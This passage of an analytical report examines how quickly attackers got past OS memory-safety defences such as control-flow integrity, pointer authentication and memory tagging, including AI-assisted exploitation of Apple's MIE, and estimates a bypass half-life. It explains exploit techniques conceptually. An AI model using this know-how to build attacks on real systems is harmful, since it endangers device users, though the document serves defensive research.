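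| Linux defence | What it does | In Linux since | Exploits able to get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelist randomization | Shuffles slots within a slab | 2016 | 66 of 68 |
| Separate buckets | Gives certain attacker-controlled objects their own caches | 2024 | 53 of 68 |
| Randomized caches | Spreads requests over 16 copies of each cache | 2023 | 19 of 68 |
| Page shuffling | Randomizes the order of larger memory blocks | 2019 | 19 of 22 |

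The expectation holds only in part. Both defences that only shuffle memory did badly, but simple separation did little better, and the defence that did best uses randomness to separate objects. Google's separation of fixed-size and variable-size allocations lasted about six weeks, less than the heap checks in Windows XP. How finely a defence divides memory seems to matter more than whether it uses randomness.

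The counts are a limited measure of lifespan because many of the 121 exploits must be older than the defences added in 2023 and 2024. They show whether a known technique would still work, not how quickly attackers adapted. They are also a lower bound on what attackers can do, since Hu and colleagues left out exploits held by governments and criminals.

Separation's second requirement, that memory never changes groups, has also been a weakness. When every slot in a slab is free, the kernel can take the memory back and give it to a different cache. Cross-cache attacks, which exploit this recycling, were long too unreliable to be practical against general-purpose caches. *SLUBStick* (2024) used timing differences in the allocator to raise the success rate above 99 percent for caches whose slabs occupy one page, and to 82 percent for those with larger slabs. It made an old attack idea reliable,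 and AI agents could reduce the effort that this kind of work takes.

Stronger separation may even have helped cross-cache attacks. In *Slab allocator hardening and cross-cache attacks*, Popov (2025) told kernel developers that randomized caches and separate buckets blocked simple use-after-free exploits on a current Ubuntu server but made the cross-cache versions "completely stable". Popov suspected that the vulnerable objects' cache now had less unrelated traffic, giving the attacker more control. A reply in Openwall's *Slab allocator hardening and cross-cache attacks* (2025) agreed that separating objects must be combined with SLAB_VIRTUAL.

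Linux had not adopted SLAB_VIRTUAL by the time Hu and colleagues published in February 2026, more than two years after Google began testing it. More generally, the conference abstract *More Bang for Your Bug!* (Vela Nava and Meyer, 2024) reports that some kernel mitigations add heavy overhead, others fail to address whole classes of vulnerability, and users have little information for choosing between them. Because Apple controls its own processors, it could move some of the checking into hardware, which it did in September 2025 with memory tagging on the iPhone 17.

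## How long did control-flow integrity hold?

Control-flow integrity (CFI) assumes that an attacker has already corrupted useful data in a program's memory, which heap hardening tries to prevent. It checks the program's jumps and blocks any that fall outside a set of permitted destinations. Microsoft, Google, Intel and Apple have all built some form of CFI into their products. Researchers published a serious weakness in the lowest-overhead form before Microsoft shipped it.

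### Checking every indirect jump

Most jumps go to a fixed destination written into the code, which an attacker cannot alter once code memory is read-only. Indirect jumps are vulnerable because the program looks up their destination while it runs. Some are calls through a function pointer, which stores a function's address, and others are returns, which rely on the return address on the stack. Code-reuse attacks usually begin by corrupting one of these stored addresses.

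*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) proposed a defence in which a tool first works out which destinations each indirect jump may legitimately reach. The tool then labels each permitted destination with a number that appears nowhere else in the code. Before each indirect jump, it adds a check that stops the program if the destination lacks the expected label.

The labels are not secret. Abadi and colleagues criticised defences that rely on secret values, including canaries and ASLR, because a lucky or determined attacker can learn the value. CFI instead assumes that attackers cannot rewrite the code, which would let them remove the checks, and that the processor does not run data, which would let them plant a matching label in data of their own. Windows had gained non-executable memory only six months earlier. Given these assumptions, the team proved for a simplified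 model of a processor that even an attacker who controls all of a program's data memory cannot make it leave the permitted routes.

The checks slowed standard benchmark programs by 16 percent on average and 45 percent at worst. The researchers also examined well-known attacks by hand, including the Blaster and Slammer worms. They judged that CFI would have stopped all but the Nimda worm and a few similar attacks, which tricked programs into launching the wrong software without diverting any jump. The test was weak because nobody had written those attacks with CFI in mind. Abadi and colleagues called CFI "not a panacea", because an attack that follows only permitted routes gets through.

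### How many destinations remain?

The strength of CFI depends on how many places in the code an attacker can still send the program. Suppose a photo editor has two megabytes of code, and its toolbar buttons use a pointer to call the functions that rotate, crop or save a picture. Without any defence, an attacker who corrupts that pointer can send the program to any of about two million positions in the code.

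A coarse policy keeps one list of allowed functions for the whole program. If the editor calls 400 functions through pointers, a corrupted toolbar button can reach all 400, including one that deletes files. A finer policy groups functions by the type of data they accept. Rotate, crop and save each take one picture, and if nine other functions do too, the button can reach all 12, while a perfect policy would allow only rotate, crop and save.

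Returns raise the same problem. If 300 places in the editor call a function that writes to a log, a fixed list must let that function return to any of the 300. A shadow stack, a protected second copy of the return addresses, allows only one because it records which place made the call. Abadi and colleagues built a shadow stack on top of their checks, though some later designs left it out for speed.

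These differences look small as percentages. In the photo editor, the coarse policy removes 99.98 percent of the possible destinations and the finer one 99.9994 percent. *Control-Flow Integrity* (Burow, Carr and colleagues, 2016), a survey with the same title as the original proposal, found that every design reported a cut of more than 99 percent, so the figure could not separate strong designs from weak ones. A large cut can also leave an attacker enough destinations. *Control-Flow Bending* (Carlini, Barresi and colleagues) gave the example of a program with ten megabytes of code. A 99 percent cut still leaves 100,000 destinations, and an attacker usually needs only a handful of useful ones.

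No tool can build the perfect list of allowed targets for a real program. It has to work out in advance which functions each pointer might hold, and where the analysis is uncertain, it must permit every candidate or risk breaking the program. Burow and colleagues give an example in which a pointer holds one function in one branch and a different function in the other. A person can see which function belongs in each branch, but a tool that goes by type allows both functions in both. The 2005 prototype let each indirect call reach any function whose address the program used. Abadi and colleagues thought that even a single label for the whole program would help, because it blocks jumps into the middle of a function, which some attacks need.

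### The attacks of 2014 and 2015

The looser forms of control-flow integrity (CFI) did not hold for long. In May 2014, *Out Of Control* showed that return-oriented programming was still possible under these designs, using a working exploit against Internet Explorer. In August, *Stitching the Gadgets* (Davi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2014) showed the same for several coarse-grained proposals. In both cases, the list of permitted destinations was long enough to leave attackers the code they needed to assemble an attack.

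The obvious response was to shorten the list of permitted jumps. In August 2015, Carlini and colleagues examined how much the shortest possible list would achieve. Their ideal policy permits a jump only if some harmless run of the program makes the same jump. Nobody knows how to build such a policy, but any attack that works against it would also work against every real policy that relies on a fixed list. They tested six real programs, allowing the attacker to write anywhere in memory at a single moment, and powerful attacks remained possible in five.

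CFI's protection is limited because large programs legitimately do powerful things, such as writing files and starting other programs, and an attacker who controls a program's data can steer it among these actions. Adding a shadow stack stopped the attacker from running arbitrary code in three of the six programs. Carlini and colleagues concluded that CFI without a shadow stack was broken, and that CFI at its best was neither fully broken nor fully secure.

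Two months later, *Control jujutsu* (2015) reported weaknesses in fine-grained CFI even with an unlimited number of labels. This problem was less abstract because it concerned the lists of allowed targets that a strong analysis tool would produce for real software. Together, the two papers shifted criticism from careless implementations to the idea of a fixed list.

### What vendors shipped

Microsoft released Control Flow Guard in November 2014, in an optional update to Windows 8.1. It enforced a coarse policy of a kind that researchers had shown how to defeat six months earlier. As Trail of Bits' *Let's talk about CFI* (2016) explains, each running program has a single list of valid destinations, and the guard allows a call to any of them. It does not check returns. By 2016, Clang, a widely used compiler for C and C++, offered finer checks based on types, and Google has shipped Android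 phones with a kernel built with such checks since 2018.

The first bypass of Control Flow Guard came within about four months of its release. In March 2015, Francisco Falcón of Core Security described an Adobe Flash exploit that worked on Windows 8.1 with the guard active by using code the guard did not cover. Mimoso reports in *Control Flow Guard Mitigation Bypass* that Jared DeMott was due to present another bypass in September 2015, which Microsoft had decided not to fix or reward.

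Microsoft did pay for other bypasses, through a bounty programme started in 2013. The rules excluded several known gaps in Control Flow Guard, among them corrupted return addresses, permitted functions called out of context, and program components built without the guard. In June 2018, Microsoft dropped the guard from the programme. Microsoft (2018) said that it now understood the guard's limits and would learn little from more bypasses until it had improved the design. It kept the guard in Windows as an extra layer of defence.

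McGarr (2025), in *Out Of Control*, a conference talk on Windows, explains that Microsoft tried to add a check on each function's type, called eXtended Flow Guard, but never finished deploying it and has since deprecated it. Ordinary Windows programs therefore still rely on one list each. McGarr also says that attackers "started to just avoid CFG" (Control Flow Guard), for example by going back to corrupting return addresses.

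Protecting returns took several more years. Microsoft tried a software scheme called Return Flow Guard but abandoned it after its own red team, which attacks the company's products to test them, found problems. The lasting solution was a hardware shadow stack. Intel published the specification in 2016, and TechSpot expected the first chips in the second half of 2020 (*Intel will debut malware-fighting technology in Tiger Lake mobile CPUs*). On these chips, every call stores the return address on both the ordinary stack and the shadow stack, which ordinary writes cannot change. When the function returns, the processor compares the two copies and raises an error if they differ.

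Windows 10 added support for shadow stacks in ordinary programs with version 1903, in 2019. The kernel was harder to protect because, although it guards the list of destinations and the shadow stack for ordinary programs, an attacker who can already write to kernel memory could tamper with the kernel's own copies. Microsoft solved this by moving control of those copies to its hypervisor, a layer that runs beneath the operating system. By McGarr's dates, Control Flow Guard reached the Windows kernel in 2017, with Windows 10 version 1703, and shadow stacks followed in 2022, with Windows 11 version 22H2.

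Shadow stacks are much more widely available than they are used. Jullian and Aulnette (2025), in *Analyzing the Windows kernel shadow stack mitigation*, found that Windows 11 version 24H2 still left kernel shadow stacks off by default. They suspect a compatibility problem, because some third-party drivers overwrite their own return addresses to disguise their code. Linux has been even slower. Linus Torvalds rejected an early version of Intel's shadow-stack code, which was later merged into Linux 6.6 (Phoronix, *Intel Shadow Stack Finally Merged For Linux 6.6*, 2023). It protects programs but not the kernel itself, and the GNU C library, which has to support it, leaves it off by default.

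### Signing pointers instead of listing them

Arm, whose processor designs are used in most phones, protects pointers by signing them instead of keeping a list of destinations. It announced this feature, called pointer authentication, in 2016, and Apple first shipped it in the iPhone XS in September 2018. The processor computes a short signature from the pointer, a secret key and some context, and stores it in the pointer's unused bits. It checks the signature before the program uses the pointer, and a mismatch normally crashes the program. The design rests on the assumptions that attackers cannot obtain a valid signature for a pointer they have chosen, and that guessing is impractical because each wrong guess causes a crash.

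The first of those assumptions failed in under five months. In February 2019 Brandon Azad of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, showed that an attacker with a memory corruption flaw could get valid signatures for kernel pointers on the iPhone XS. The weakness was in how the iPhone's kernel used the feature, so Apple could work on it through software updates.

The assumption that a wrong guess crashes the program failed in 2022 with PACMAN, an attack on Apple's M1 chip. PACMAN tests guesses during speculative execution, when the processor runs ahead of the program and wrong guesses do not cause a crash, so the attacker can try every possible 16-bit signature. The attacker still needs a separate flaw to overwrite a pointer. The weakness is in the chip, so software updates cannot easily fix it. Na and colleagues cite PACMAN as one of only two published cases in which speculative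 execution had defeated a defence against memory corruption. The other was an attack on ASLR.

In 2005, Abadi and colleagues objected to defenses that depend on secrets. Their objection therefore applies to pointer authentication but not to Intel's shadow stacks, which have no secret to leak.

### Attacks that never leave the permitted routes

A data-only attack changes a program's data without diverting any of its jumps. Suppose a program stores a value that records whether the current user is an administrator. If an attacker overwrites that value, the program opens its administrative functions through legitimate jumps. CFI would not detect the attack, because it checks where a program jumps and not whether the data that led it there is genuine.

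Carlini and colleagues use "data-only attack" strictly, for attacks whose sequence of instructions could also occur in some harmless run. Changing the name of a program that the software is about to launch is one example. The attacks that survived their ideal policy were a broader class, in which the attacker may also redirect a function pointer to another destination the policy permits. CFI limits the available destinations in that broader class but does nothing to stop strict data-only attacks.

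Abadi and colleagues excluded data-only attacks from CFI's scope in 2005, and Burow and colleagues point out that CFI does not try to prevent memory corruption. By 2016 researchers had also shown that attackers could chain data-only steps to perform general computation, which goes well beyond the administrator example. Other defences do little to stop these attacks, and Jacobs and colleagues observe that few mitigations keep attackers from knowing what a program's ordinary data means. They also say that CFI's protection depends on the surrounding code, since rewriting part of a protected C program in Rust, a memory-safe language, can reopen a route for hijacking.

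### Did CFI fail, or did attackers go around it?

The dates differ sharply between the three main forms.

| Defence | First shipment | First weakness | First bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control Flow Guard | November 2014 | May 2014, for coarse policies in general | March 2015 |
| Pointer authentication on iPhones | September 2018 | February 2019 | February 2019 |
| Shadow stacks for Windows programs | 2019, with Intel chips from 2020 | No clear date | No clear date |

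Judging by these dates, Control Flow Guard failed early. Its first weakness was public six months before it shipped, and the first bypass came four months after release. There is no firm date for when bypasses became routine, but by June 2018, three and a half years after release, Microsoft saw little value in collecting more of them. Microsoft's retreat from eXtended Flow Guard also suggests that tightening the list of allowed call targets was harder or less worthwhile than the company had hoped.

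Control Flow Guard may still have worked within a narrow scope and pushed attackers toward other methods. McGarr's account supports this, since attackers would have had no reason to return to older methods if the guard hadn't hindered them. Microsoft reported in 2018 that the number of vulnerabilities exploited in real attacks had fallen steadily for eight years, and partly credited mitigations including Control Flow Guard. But the decline began around 2010, four years before the guard existed, so the guard can explain only the later part.

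The spread of data-only attacks is also weaker evidence for CFI's effectiveness than it first appears. In the Windows kernel, splintersfury dates the shift to these attacks to between 2013 and 2017 and attributes it to earlier protections that stopped the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory. Control Flow Guard reached the kernel only near the end of that period, in 2016 by splintersfury's dating. On Linux, where kernel CFI was optional, many attackers never switched to data-only attacks. Function pointers, which CFI is meant to protect, were a common target in the public kernel exploits that Hu and colleagues studied.

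Shadow stacks are the best evidence that CFI held. Carlini and colleagues found that shadow stacks prevented arbitrary code execution in half the programs tested, and McGarr judges them the stronger of the two control-flow defences in the Windows kernel. But McGarr noted in August 2025 that research on getting code to run with both defences enabled was still limited. Attackers have little reason to study a defence that many systems leave off, so the good record of shadow stacks may be partly due to a lack of attention.

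AI agents could widen the gap between coarse and strict forms of CFI. A coarse list permits hundreds or thousands of destinations, and a machine can search them for useful ones much faster than a person can. A strict shadow stack permits only one destination for each return, so searching for others doesn't help an attacker. Data-only attacks require patient study of how a program uses its data, which CFI does not make harder.

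## How long has memory tagging held?

Phones have offered memory tagging since October 2023, and researchers got past each of its two main versions, Google's and Apple's, in under eight months. Unlike control-flow integrity, which checks only a program's jumps, tagging checks its reads and writes. It labels each block of memory and each pointer, and the processor stops any access where the two labels differ. That should catch much memory corruption at the first bad access, before the attacker has changed anything useful.

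### A label on every 16 bytes

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives each 16-byte block of memory a 4-bit tag. When a program requests memory, the allocator picks a tag at random, puts it on every block of the new object, and returns a pointer with the same tag in its unused top bits. At each later read or write, the processor compares the pointer's tag with the memory's. If they differ, the processor raises a fault and the operating system normally ends the program. The tags take up about 3 percent of memory.

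Suppose a program stores a user's name in 64 bytes, which is four blocks, and the allocator gives them tag 6. The next object has tag 11. If the name is too long, the program tries to write to the fifth block through a pointer tagged 6, and the processor stops the write because the tags don't match. The same check stops a use-after-free if the program frees the name, the allocator reuses the slot with tag 3, and the program then uses an old pointer tagged 6. But the check doesn't detect an overflow that stays inside one object, because the whole object has one tag.

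With only 16 tags, some bad accesses get through by chance. If the allocator chooses the new tag at random, a stale pointer matches it 1 time in 16. *MTE as a microscope* (Avraham and Ke, 2026) calculates that an exploit needing three matches in a row succeeds about once in 4,096 attempts, or (1/16)^3. That assumes each step needs a fresh guess, which is not true if the attacker has already learned the tag.

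Memory tags have only four bits, far fewer than address randomization typically uses. An attacker who can keep trying against fresh tags has a better than even chance of guessing correctly after 11 attempts, compared with about 45,000 for 16-bit ASLR. The main protection is that a wrong guess normally crashes the program on the victim's machine, so limiting failed attempts makes tagging much more effective.

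Because memory tagging relies on luck, it has a reputation as a debugging aid. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) think this underrates it. The flaws behind high-end spyware can be worth millions of dollars, and sellers recover that cost by using the same exploit many times. If an exploit keeps crashing its targets, victims may notice, and the crash reports can lead the vendor to the flaw. Avraham and Ke, of the security firm Jamf, found a flaw in much this way, though no attack was involved, when an iPhone 17 Pro crashed because of a use-after-free in iOS's networking code. On an older phone, the same flaw causes no crash and leaves no log entry.

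### Immediate and delayed faults

In synchronous mode, the processor stops an access with mismatched tags before it takes effect. In asynchronous mode, it lets the access through and sets a flag, which the operating system checks at the program's next system call. By then the memory is already corrupt, although the program has usually had no chance to affect anything outside itself. A third mode checks reads synchronously and writes asynchronously, which Noh and colleagues consider a poor choice for security because writes cause most corruption.

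The reason to accept delayed checking is speed. Noh and colleagues ran standard benchmark programs on several chips. On the fastest core of Google's Pixel 8 phone, immediate checking slowed the programs by 56 percent on average, and one took 6.64 times as long. Delayed checking slowed them by 8 percent. On Apple's M5 laptop chip, tested with a newer set of programs, immediate checking caused a slowdown of only 2 percent, although one compiler workload took 29 percent longer. The large slowdowns therefore seem to come from particular chips rather than from tagging itself.

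### Five years from announcement to phone

SPARC server processors began offering a version of memory tagging in 2016 (Serebryany, 2019). Arm announced its own in September 2018 as part of a yearly update to its processor architecture, described in *Arm A-Profile Architecture Developments 2018* (Gretton-Dann, 2018). The following August, *Memory Tagging Extension* (Bannister, 2019) made Arm's case for the feature, partly by citing Microsoft's estimate that memory-safety flaws caused 70 percent of the security issues the company fixed.

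The Pixel 8, which went on sale in October 2023, was the first phone that let its owner use memory tagging. Brand (2023), of Google's Project Zero, had been waiting for such a device since late 2017. Tagging was off by default. Google (2023) presented it that November as an option for developers who wanted to find memory errors in their apps. Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* calls the setting experimental and advises against normal use because it might make a phone slower or less stable. Google later extended tagging to people who join its protection programme for users at high risk. Avraham and Ke report that the Pixel's kernel uses the delayed mode.

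### TikTag and the graphics chip

Random tagging depends on attackers being unable to learn a tag. Na and colleagues could not model the hardware, but *TikTag* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this on real phones. Like PACMAN, the attack on Apple's signed pointers, the method made the processor check guesses while running ahead of the program. An attacker could therefore try all 16 tags on a Pixel 8 without a crash and tell from timing which one matched. The method recovered a tag more than 95 percent of the time in under four seconds, and the team used it to get past tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel. An attacker would still need a memory corruption flaw and a way to run code on the phone.

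Project Zero had looked for this kind of leak earlier and found none, but StickyTags, a paper by another group, reported finding one independently. Kim and colleagues also wrote a simple program that generated and tested random instruction sequences, and it found variants of the leak within one to two hours. Automated search could therefore find weaknesses in tagging before AI agents were any good at such work.

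Arm publicly acknowledged the leak in December 2023, two months after the Pixel 8 went on sale. Chrome's security team chose not to fix it because the affected part of the browser was never meant to keep tags secret and Chrome did not enable tagging by default. Android's team accepted that the Pixel 8 hardware was at fault, paid a reward, and decided to adjust how Android uses tagging.

The first bypass of a Pixel with tagging on worked without a leaked tag. GitHub's *Gaining kernel code execution on an MTE-enabled Pixel 8*, published on 18 March 2024, showed that a malicious app could take over the phone's kernel through a flaw in the driver for its graphics chip. PoppyGrunfeld, a user of a forum for the GrapheneOS phone system, quoted the researcher's explanation that the graphics chip reached physical memory directly, so tagging offered no protection. The design assumed that dangerous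 accesses would pass through the processor's check, but the graphics chip's accesses bypassed it. Arm had already released a fix in December 2023, and Android had released it in its March update.

GitHub's *Bypassing MTE with CVE-2025-0072* describes how the same researcher bypassed memory tagging again, using a second flaw in the same driver. Arm received the report in December 2024, and the fix came out in May 2025. Fixing the first flaw had evidently not extended tagging's protection to such accesses.

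### Apple's version

Apple had studied Arm's 2019 specification and found weaknesses it considered unacceptable in a defence meant to work during an attack. Faults could be delayed, which left attackers a moment to act, and the processor skipped its check when a program accessed untagged memory. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the two companies addressed these problems in an enhanced specification released in 2022, under which code that strays from tagged into untagged memory still needs the right tag.

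Memory Integrity Enforcement, or MIE, combines that hardware with two other layers. Apple announced it on 9 September 2025 (Willison, 2025) and shipped it that month with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air. The first layer is kalloc_type and Apple's other type-separating allocators. They can only separate whole pages of memory, which are 16 kilobytes on an iPhone, so tags protect the smaller objects that share a page. The allocator always gives neighbouring objects different tags, so an overflow into the next object fails every time instead of 15 times in 16. Using tags only where the allocators fall short also reduces overhead, which helps Apple leave immediate checking on all the time.

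The other layer keeps the tags secret. A component more privileged than the kernel guards tag storage, even if attackers have taken over the kernel. Apple designed its chips so that tags cannot influence speculative execution, which closes the leak that TikTag used. It also frequently reseeds the generator that produces the random tags and limits what other speculative leaks can reveal. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically have to combine 25 or more such leaks to succeed 95 percent of the time. MIE covers the kernel and more than 70 other processes on the phone, and other developers can opt in.

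Apple's offensive research team attacked the MIE design from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild sophisticated exploit chains that attackers had already used against Apple's devices, and also worked through recent flaws that seemed most likely to survive MIE. Apple reported that "we could not rebuild any of these chains to work around MIE", even with substantial effort and after swapping in new flaws, and illustrated the result with six real attacks. The result covers only the chains and flaws that the team selected, and Apple did not claim that no exploit could work. It acknowledged that overflows within one object can get through, but called such flaws "extremely rare" and expected even fewer of them to lead to a complete exploit.

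### Six days in spring 2026

Apple's *Operating system integrity* lists MIE on M5 processors as well as the iPhone's A19. On 25 April 2026, Bruce Dang of the security firm Calif found two flaws in macOS. Dion Blazakis joined the firm on 27 April, Josh Maine built the tools, and by 1 May they had a working exploit. The data-only attack started from an ordinary user account on an M5 Mac with kernel tagging switched on and ended with full administrative control.

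Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and assisted throughout the work. Calif wrote that the model found them quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past a new defence on its own was "tricky", and that human experts contributed there. MacRumors' *Apple Alerted to macOS Security Vulnerability Uncovered With AI Tool* (2026), summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, gives a stronger version, in which the researchers said the exploit would not have been possible with Mythos alone. Calif's chief executive, Thai Duong, said the model was good at reproducing documented techniques but had not yet shown that it could invent new ones, according to iClarified (2026). Calif is the only source for how the work was divided, and it sells expert labour. It also did not try the work without the model, so nobody knows how long the same people would have taken alone.

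Apple initially replied in mid-May that it was reviewing the report to validate it, and released fixes on 27 July in macOS 26.6. The release notes, *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (Apple, 2026), credit Calif for reporting a type confusion, in which code treats one kind of object as another, and a flaw that could disclose kernel memory. They describe the type confusion's effect only as a possible system crash, well short of what Calif demonstrated, and do not mention MIE. The same day, *Apple MIE Exploitation Challenge* (Blazakis, Dang and Maine, 2026) thanked Apple for its cooperation and promised a complete technical report after a conference talk on 5 August. Calif's list of Apple write-ups at the end of September did not include that report.

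The working exploit came 234 days after Apple announced MIE, a little under eight months. M5 laptops went on sale in October 2025, so MIE lasted just over six months on the Mac. Calif says that, to its knowledge, this was the first public exploit of its kind on MIE hardware. Attackers who keep their methods private may have been quicker.

| Event | Tagging on Pixel phones | Memory Integrity Enforcement |
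|---|---|---|
| First shipment | October 2023 | September 2025 |
| First weakness | December 2023 | No clear date |
| First bypass | March 2024 | 1 May 2026, on a Mac |
| Routine bypass | No sign of it | No sign of it |

### An attempt with an open-weight model

On 27 July, Calif challenged others to build their own exploit from the same two flaws. Matt Suiche, a security researcher, gave the task to an agent running Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* had found the model particularly good at turning partial access into complete attack chains. On 4 August, Suiche (2026) reported in *Calif MIE, Part I* that the agent had not gained administrative control after five days, 43 hours of active work and about 8.8 million tokens.

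The result is weaker evidence about tagging than it appears. The agent worked mostly in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and it is unclear whether tagging was active there. The agent wrote the account itself and attributed its failure to that environment. This was also a single run without Calif's experts, so it cannot show whether the agent needed a stronger model, human help or a real Mac to succeed. Suiche planned a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution but had not listed one by early September.

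### Did tagging fail?

Calif calls its exploit the first public bypass of MIE, which is accurate because the attack worked on a shipping product with MIE switched on. Calif also wrote that Apple never meant MIE to be hacker-proof and that the right flaws can evade it. If so, the exploit evaded tagging without breaking it. TikTag broke the assumption that tags stay secret, but Calif did not describe guessing or leaking a tag in its May account. Avraham and Ke list some type confusions, and leaks that don't corrupt memory, as outside tagging's scope.

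Memory tagging checks every access to tagged memory, whatever the attacker hopes to change. Serebryany complained in 2019 that existing mitigations almost entirely ignored attacks on data, and tagging was supposed to do better. It should stop a data-only attack that relies on a stale pointer or on an overflow into a neighbouring object. So although this exploit was data-only, it falls outside what tagging was meant to stop only if its flaws allowed accesses that tagging was never meant to catch. Calif's full report should show whether they did.

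Apple promised more from MIE than tagging alone, though. It advertised always-on memory safety protection for the kernel and argued that the flaws that could survive it were too few and too unreliable to be of much use. Calif found a usable pair within eight months. One pair cannot show how rare such flaws are, and the other evidence is mixed. Suiche's link to Calif's August talk includes the phrase "on the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities", which suggests that many flaws proved unusable. But Apple credits four parties besides Calif with finding the type confusion, so it cannot have been very hard to spot.

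Apple's central claim also remains untested in public. MIE is mainly meant to hinder makers of spyware that breaks into iPhones from outside, whereas Calif started as a user already logged in to a Mac. Getting the same access on an iPhone would usually take further exploits, each of which may also have to get past tagging. The Mac result does show that experts with a capable model can quickly find flaws that MIE does not stop. If such flaws are rare, tagging will last about as long as it takes somebody to find them, and AI can shorten that search without getting better at guessing tags.

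## Can the lifespan of a mitigation be measured as a half-life?

Memory tagging lasted less than eight months before its first bypass on both Pixel phones and Macs, while non-executable memory on Windows lasted more than four years. A half-life would summarize such cases as the time attackers need to bypass half of a group of mitigations. It would tell defenders how soon to expect a bypass and whether mitigations are bypassed sooner than they used to be. Based on the public record, the half-life to first bypass is about 1.4 years, but other reasonable ways of counting give between one and eight years.

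### The dates side by side

Peter Vreugdenhil got past ASLR on Windows in March 2010, before the Adobe Reader attack of September 2010, so the table uses the earlier date. At the Pwn2Own contest, he took over a fully patched 64-bit Windows 7 machine through Internet Explorer 8 despite ASLR and DEP, as Threatpost's *Hacker exploits IE8 on Windows 7 to Win Pwn2Own* reported. He used two flaws, and had gone looking for one that would defeat ASLR. Writing the exploit took about two weeks, according to Dark Reading's *Hacker cracks Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7*.

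| Defence | First shipment | First weakness | First bypass | Routine bypass | Years to first bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackGuard canaries | December 1997 | December 1997 | 1999 | No clear date | 1.5 |
| DEP on Windows | August 2004 | January 2005 | By November 2008 | About 2012 | 4.3 |
| Heap checks in Windows XP | August 2004 | January 2005 | No clear date | No clear date | Unknown |
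| ASLR on Windows | January 2007 | June 2002 | March 2010 | About 2012 | 3.2 |
| KASLR on Linux | 2014 | March 2013 | No clear date | No single date | Unknown |
| Control Flow Guard | November 2014 | May 2014 | March 2015 | No clear date | 0.4 |
| Pointer authentication on iPhones | September 2018 | February 2019 | February 2019 | No clear date | 0.4 |
| Shadow stacks for Windows programs | 2019, with chips from 2020 | No clear date | None on record | None on record | 6 so far |
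| kalloc_type on iPhones | 2021 | No clear date | No clear date | No clear date | Unknown |
| Google's first trial heap defences | August 2022 | No clear date | By June 2023 | No clear date | 0.8 |
| Google's split between fixed and variable sizes | June 2023 | No clear date | July 2023 | No clear date | 0.1 |
| Randomized caches | 2023 | No clear date | By 2025 | No clear date | 2.0 |
| Memory tagging on Pixel phones | October 2023 | December 2023 | March 2024 | No sign of it | 0.4 |
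| Memory Integrity Enforcement | September 2025 | No clear date | May 2026 | No sign of it | 0.6 |

Some entries are approximate. The StackGuard bypass is dated only to the year, so 1.5 is a midpoint, and "by" marks the latest possible date. The first-weakness column is unsuitable for estimating a half-life because it gives ASLR, KASLR and Control Flow Guard negative lifespans.

### Counting the survivors

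Averaging the last column would leave out shadow stacks, which have no bypass yet, and leaving out survivors makes any group look shorter-lived than it is. Cobalt's *Half-Life Tells the Whole Remediation Story* gives an example from the flaws that professional security testers report to their clients. The flaws that were fixed took 67 days on average, but the half-life was 3.2 years when the unfixed ones were included.

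Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a study ends with some patients still alive, and they handle it with survival analysis. A patient still alive after six years contributes six years of observation and no death, which statisticians call a "censored" observation. For mitigations, the method calculates the hazard rate by dividing the number of bypasses by the total years at risk. Each mitigation in the group contributes the years it was in use before its first bypass, or up to today if it has none.

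Suppose attackers bypassed one mitigation after a year and another after three years, and a third has held for six. That is two bypasses in ten years of combined exposure, so the hazard rate is 0.2 a year. If that rate stays constant, the share of mitigations not yet bypassed after t years is e^(−0.2t), and the half-life is ln 2 / 0.2, or about 3.5 years. The two known lifespans average only two years, but that average leaves out the mitigation that has held.

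Seven bypasses in 35 years at risk would give the same rate and half-life as two in ten years, but the estimate would be more reliable because chance matters less as the count rises. If bypasses arrive independently and at random, the 95 percent range for the half-life is roughly 1.7 to 8.6 years with seven bypasses in 35 years, and about one to 29 years with two in ten. Even seven bypasses are too few to tell whether a defence needs replacing every other year or lasts most of a decade.

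### A half-life for the table

Eleven rows of the table have a usable figure in the last column. Together they cover ten bypasses in 19.7 years at risk, which gives a hazard rate of about 0.5 a year and a half-life of 1.4 years. The 95 percent range for the half-life is about nine months to nearly three years.

That range accounts only for chance, and the choice of cases matters as much. Excluding shadow stacks lowers the half-life to just under a year. Excluding Google's three defences, which were attacked on contest kernels rather than ordinary products, raises it to 1.7 years.

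The estimate changes far more if a mitigation's life ends at routine bypass. Only DEP and ASLR on Windows have dates for routine bypass, roughly 7.5 and five years after release. Shadow stacks and the two forms of tagging count as survivors, which makes two events in about 23 combined years at risk. That gives a half-life of around eight years, with a range from two years to 65. The public record therefore gives defenders almost no guidance on when ordinary criminals will be able to bypass a mitigation.

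### The RAND study

Survival analysis is common in research on security flaws. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) reviews earlier work, including a study that treated the publication of an exploit as the equivalent of a patient's death, and *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies the method to flaws in the Linux kernel. The nearest analogue to the lifespan of a mitigation is the lifespan of an exploit. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, analysed 207 zero-day exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group it calls BUSBY.

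Ablon and Bogart measured an exploit's lifespan from when BUSBY found the flaw to when somebody else made it public, and treated exploits that were still secret in March 2016 as censored. They excluded exploits whose status was uncertain or whose dates were missing, and 13 whose flaws could not be patched in the usual way because the vendor had stopped issuing fixes for the product. They also excluded exploits for flaws that had disappeared when developers rewrote the code and for flaws that BUSBY itself had disclosed, which left 127 exploits.

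They first used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate survival without assuming a constant hazard. At each death, in order, the method lowers the surviving share by the fraction of exploits still at risk that died. Half the exploits had died by 5.07 years, with a 95 percent range of 3.71 to 7.55. A quarter died within about 1.5 years, and a quarter lasted more than 9.5 years.

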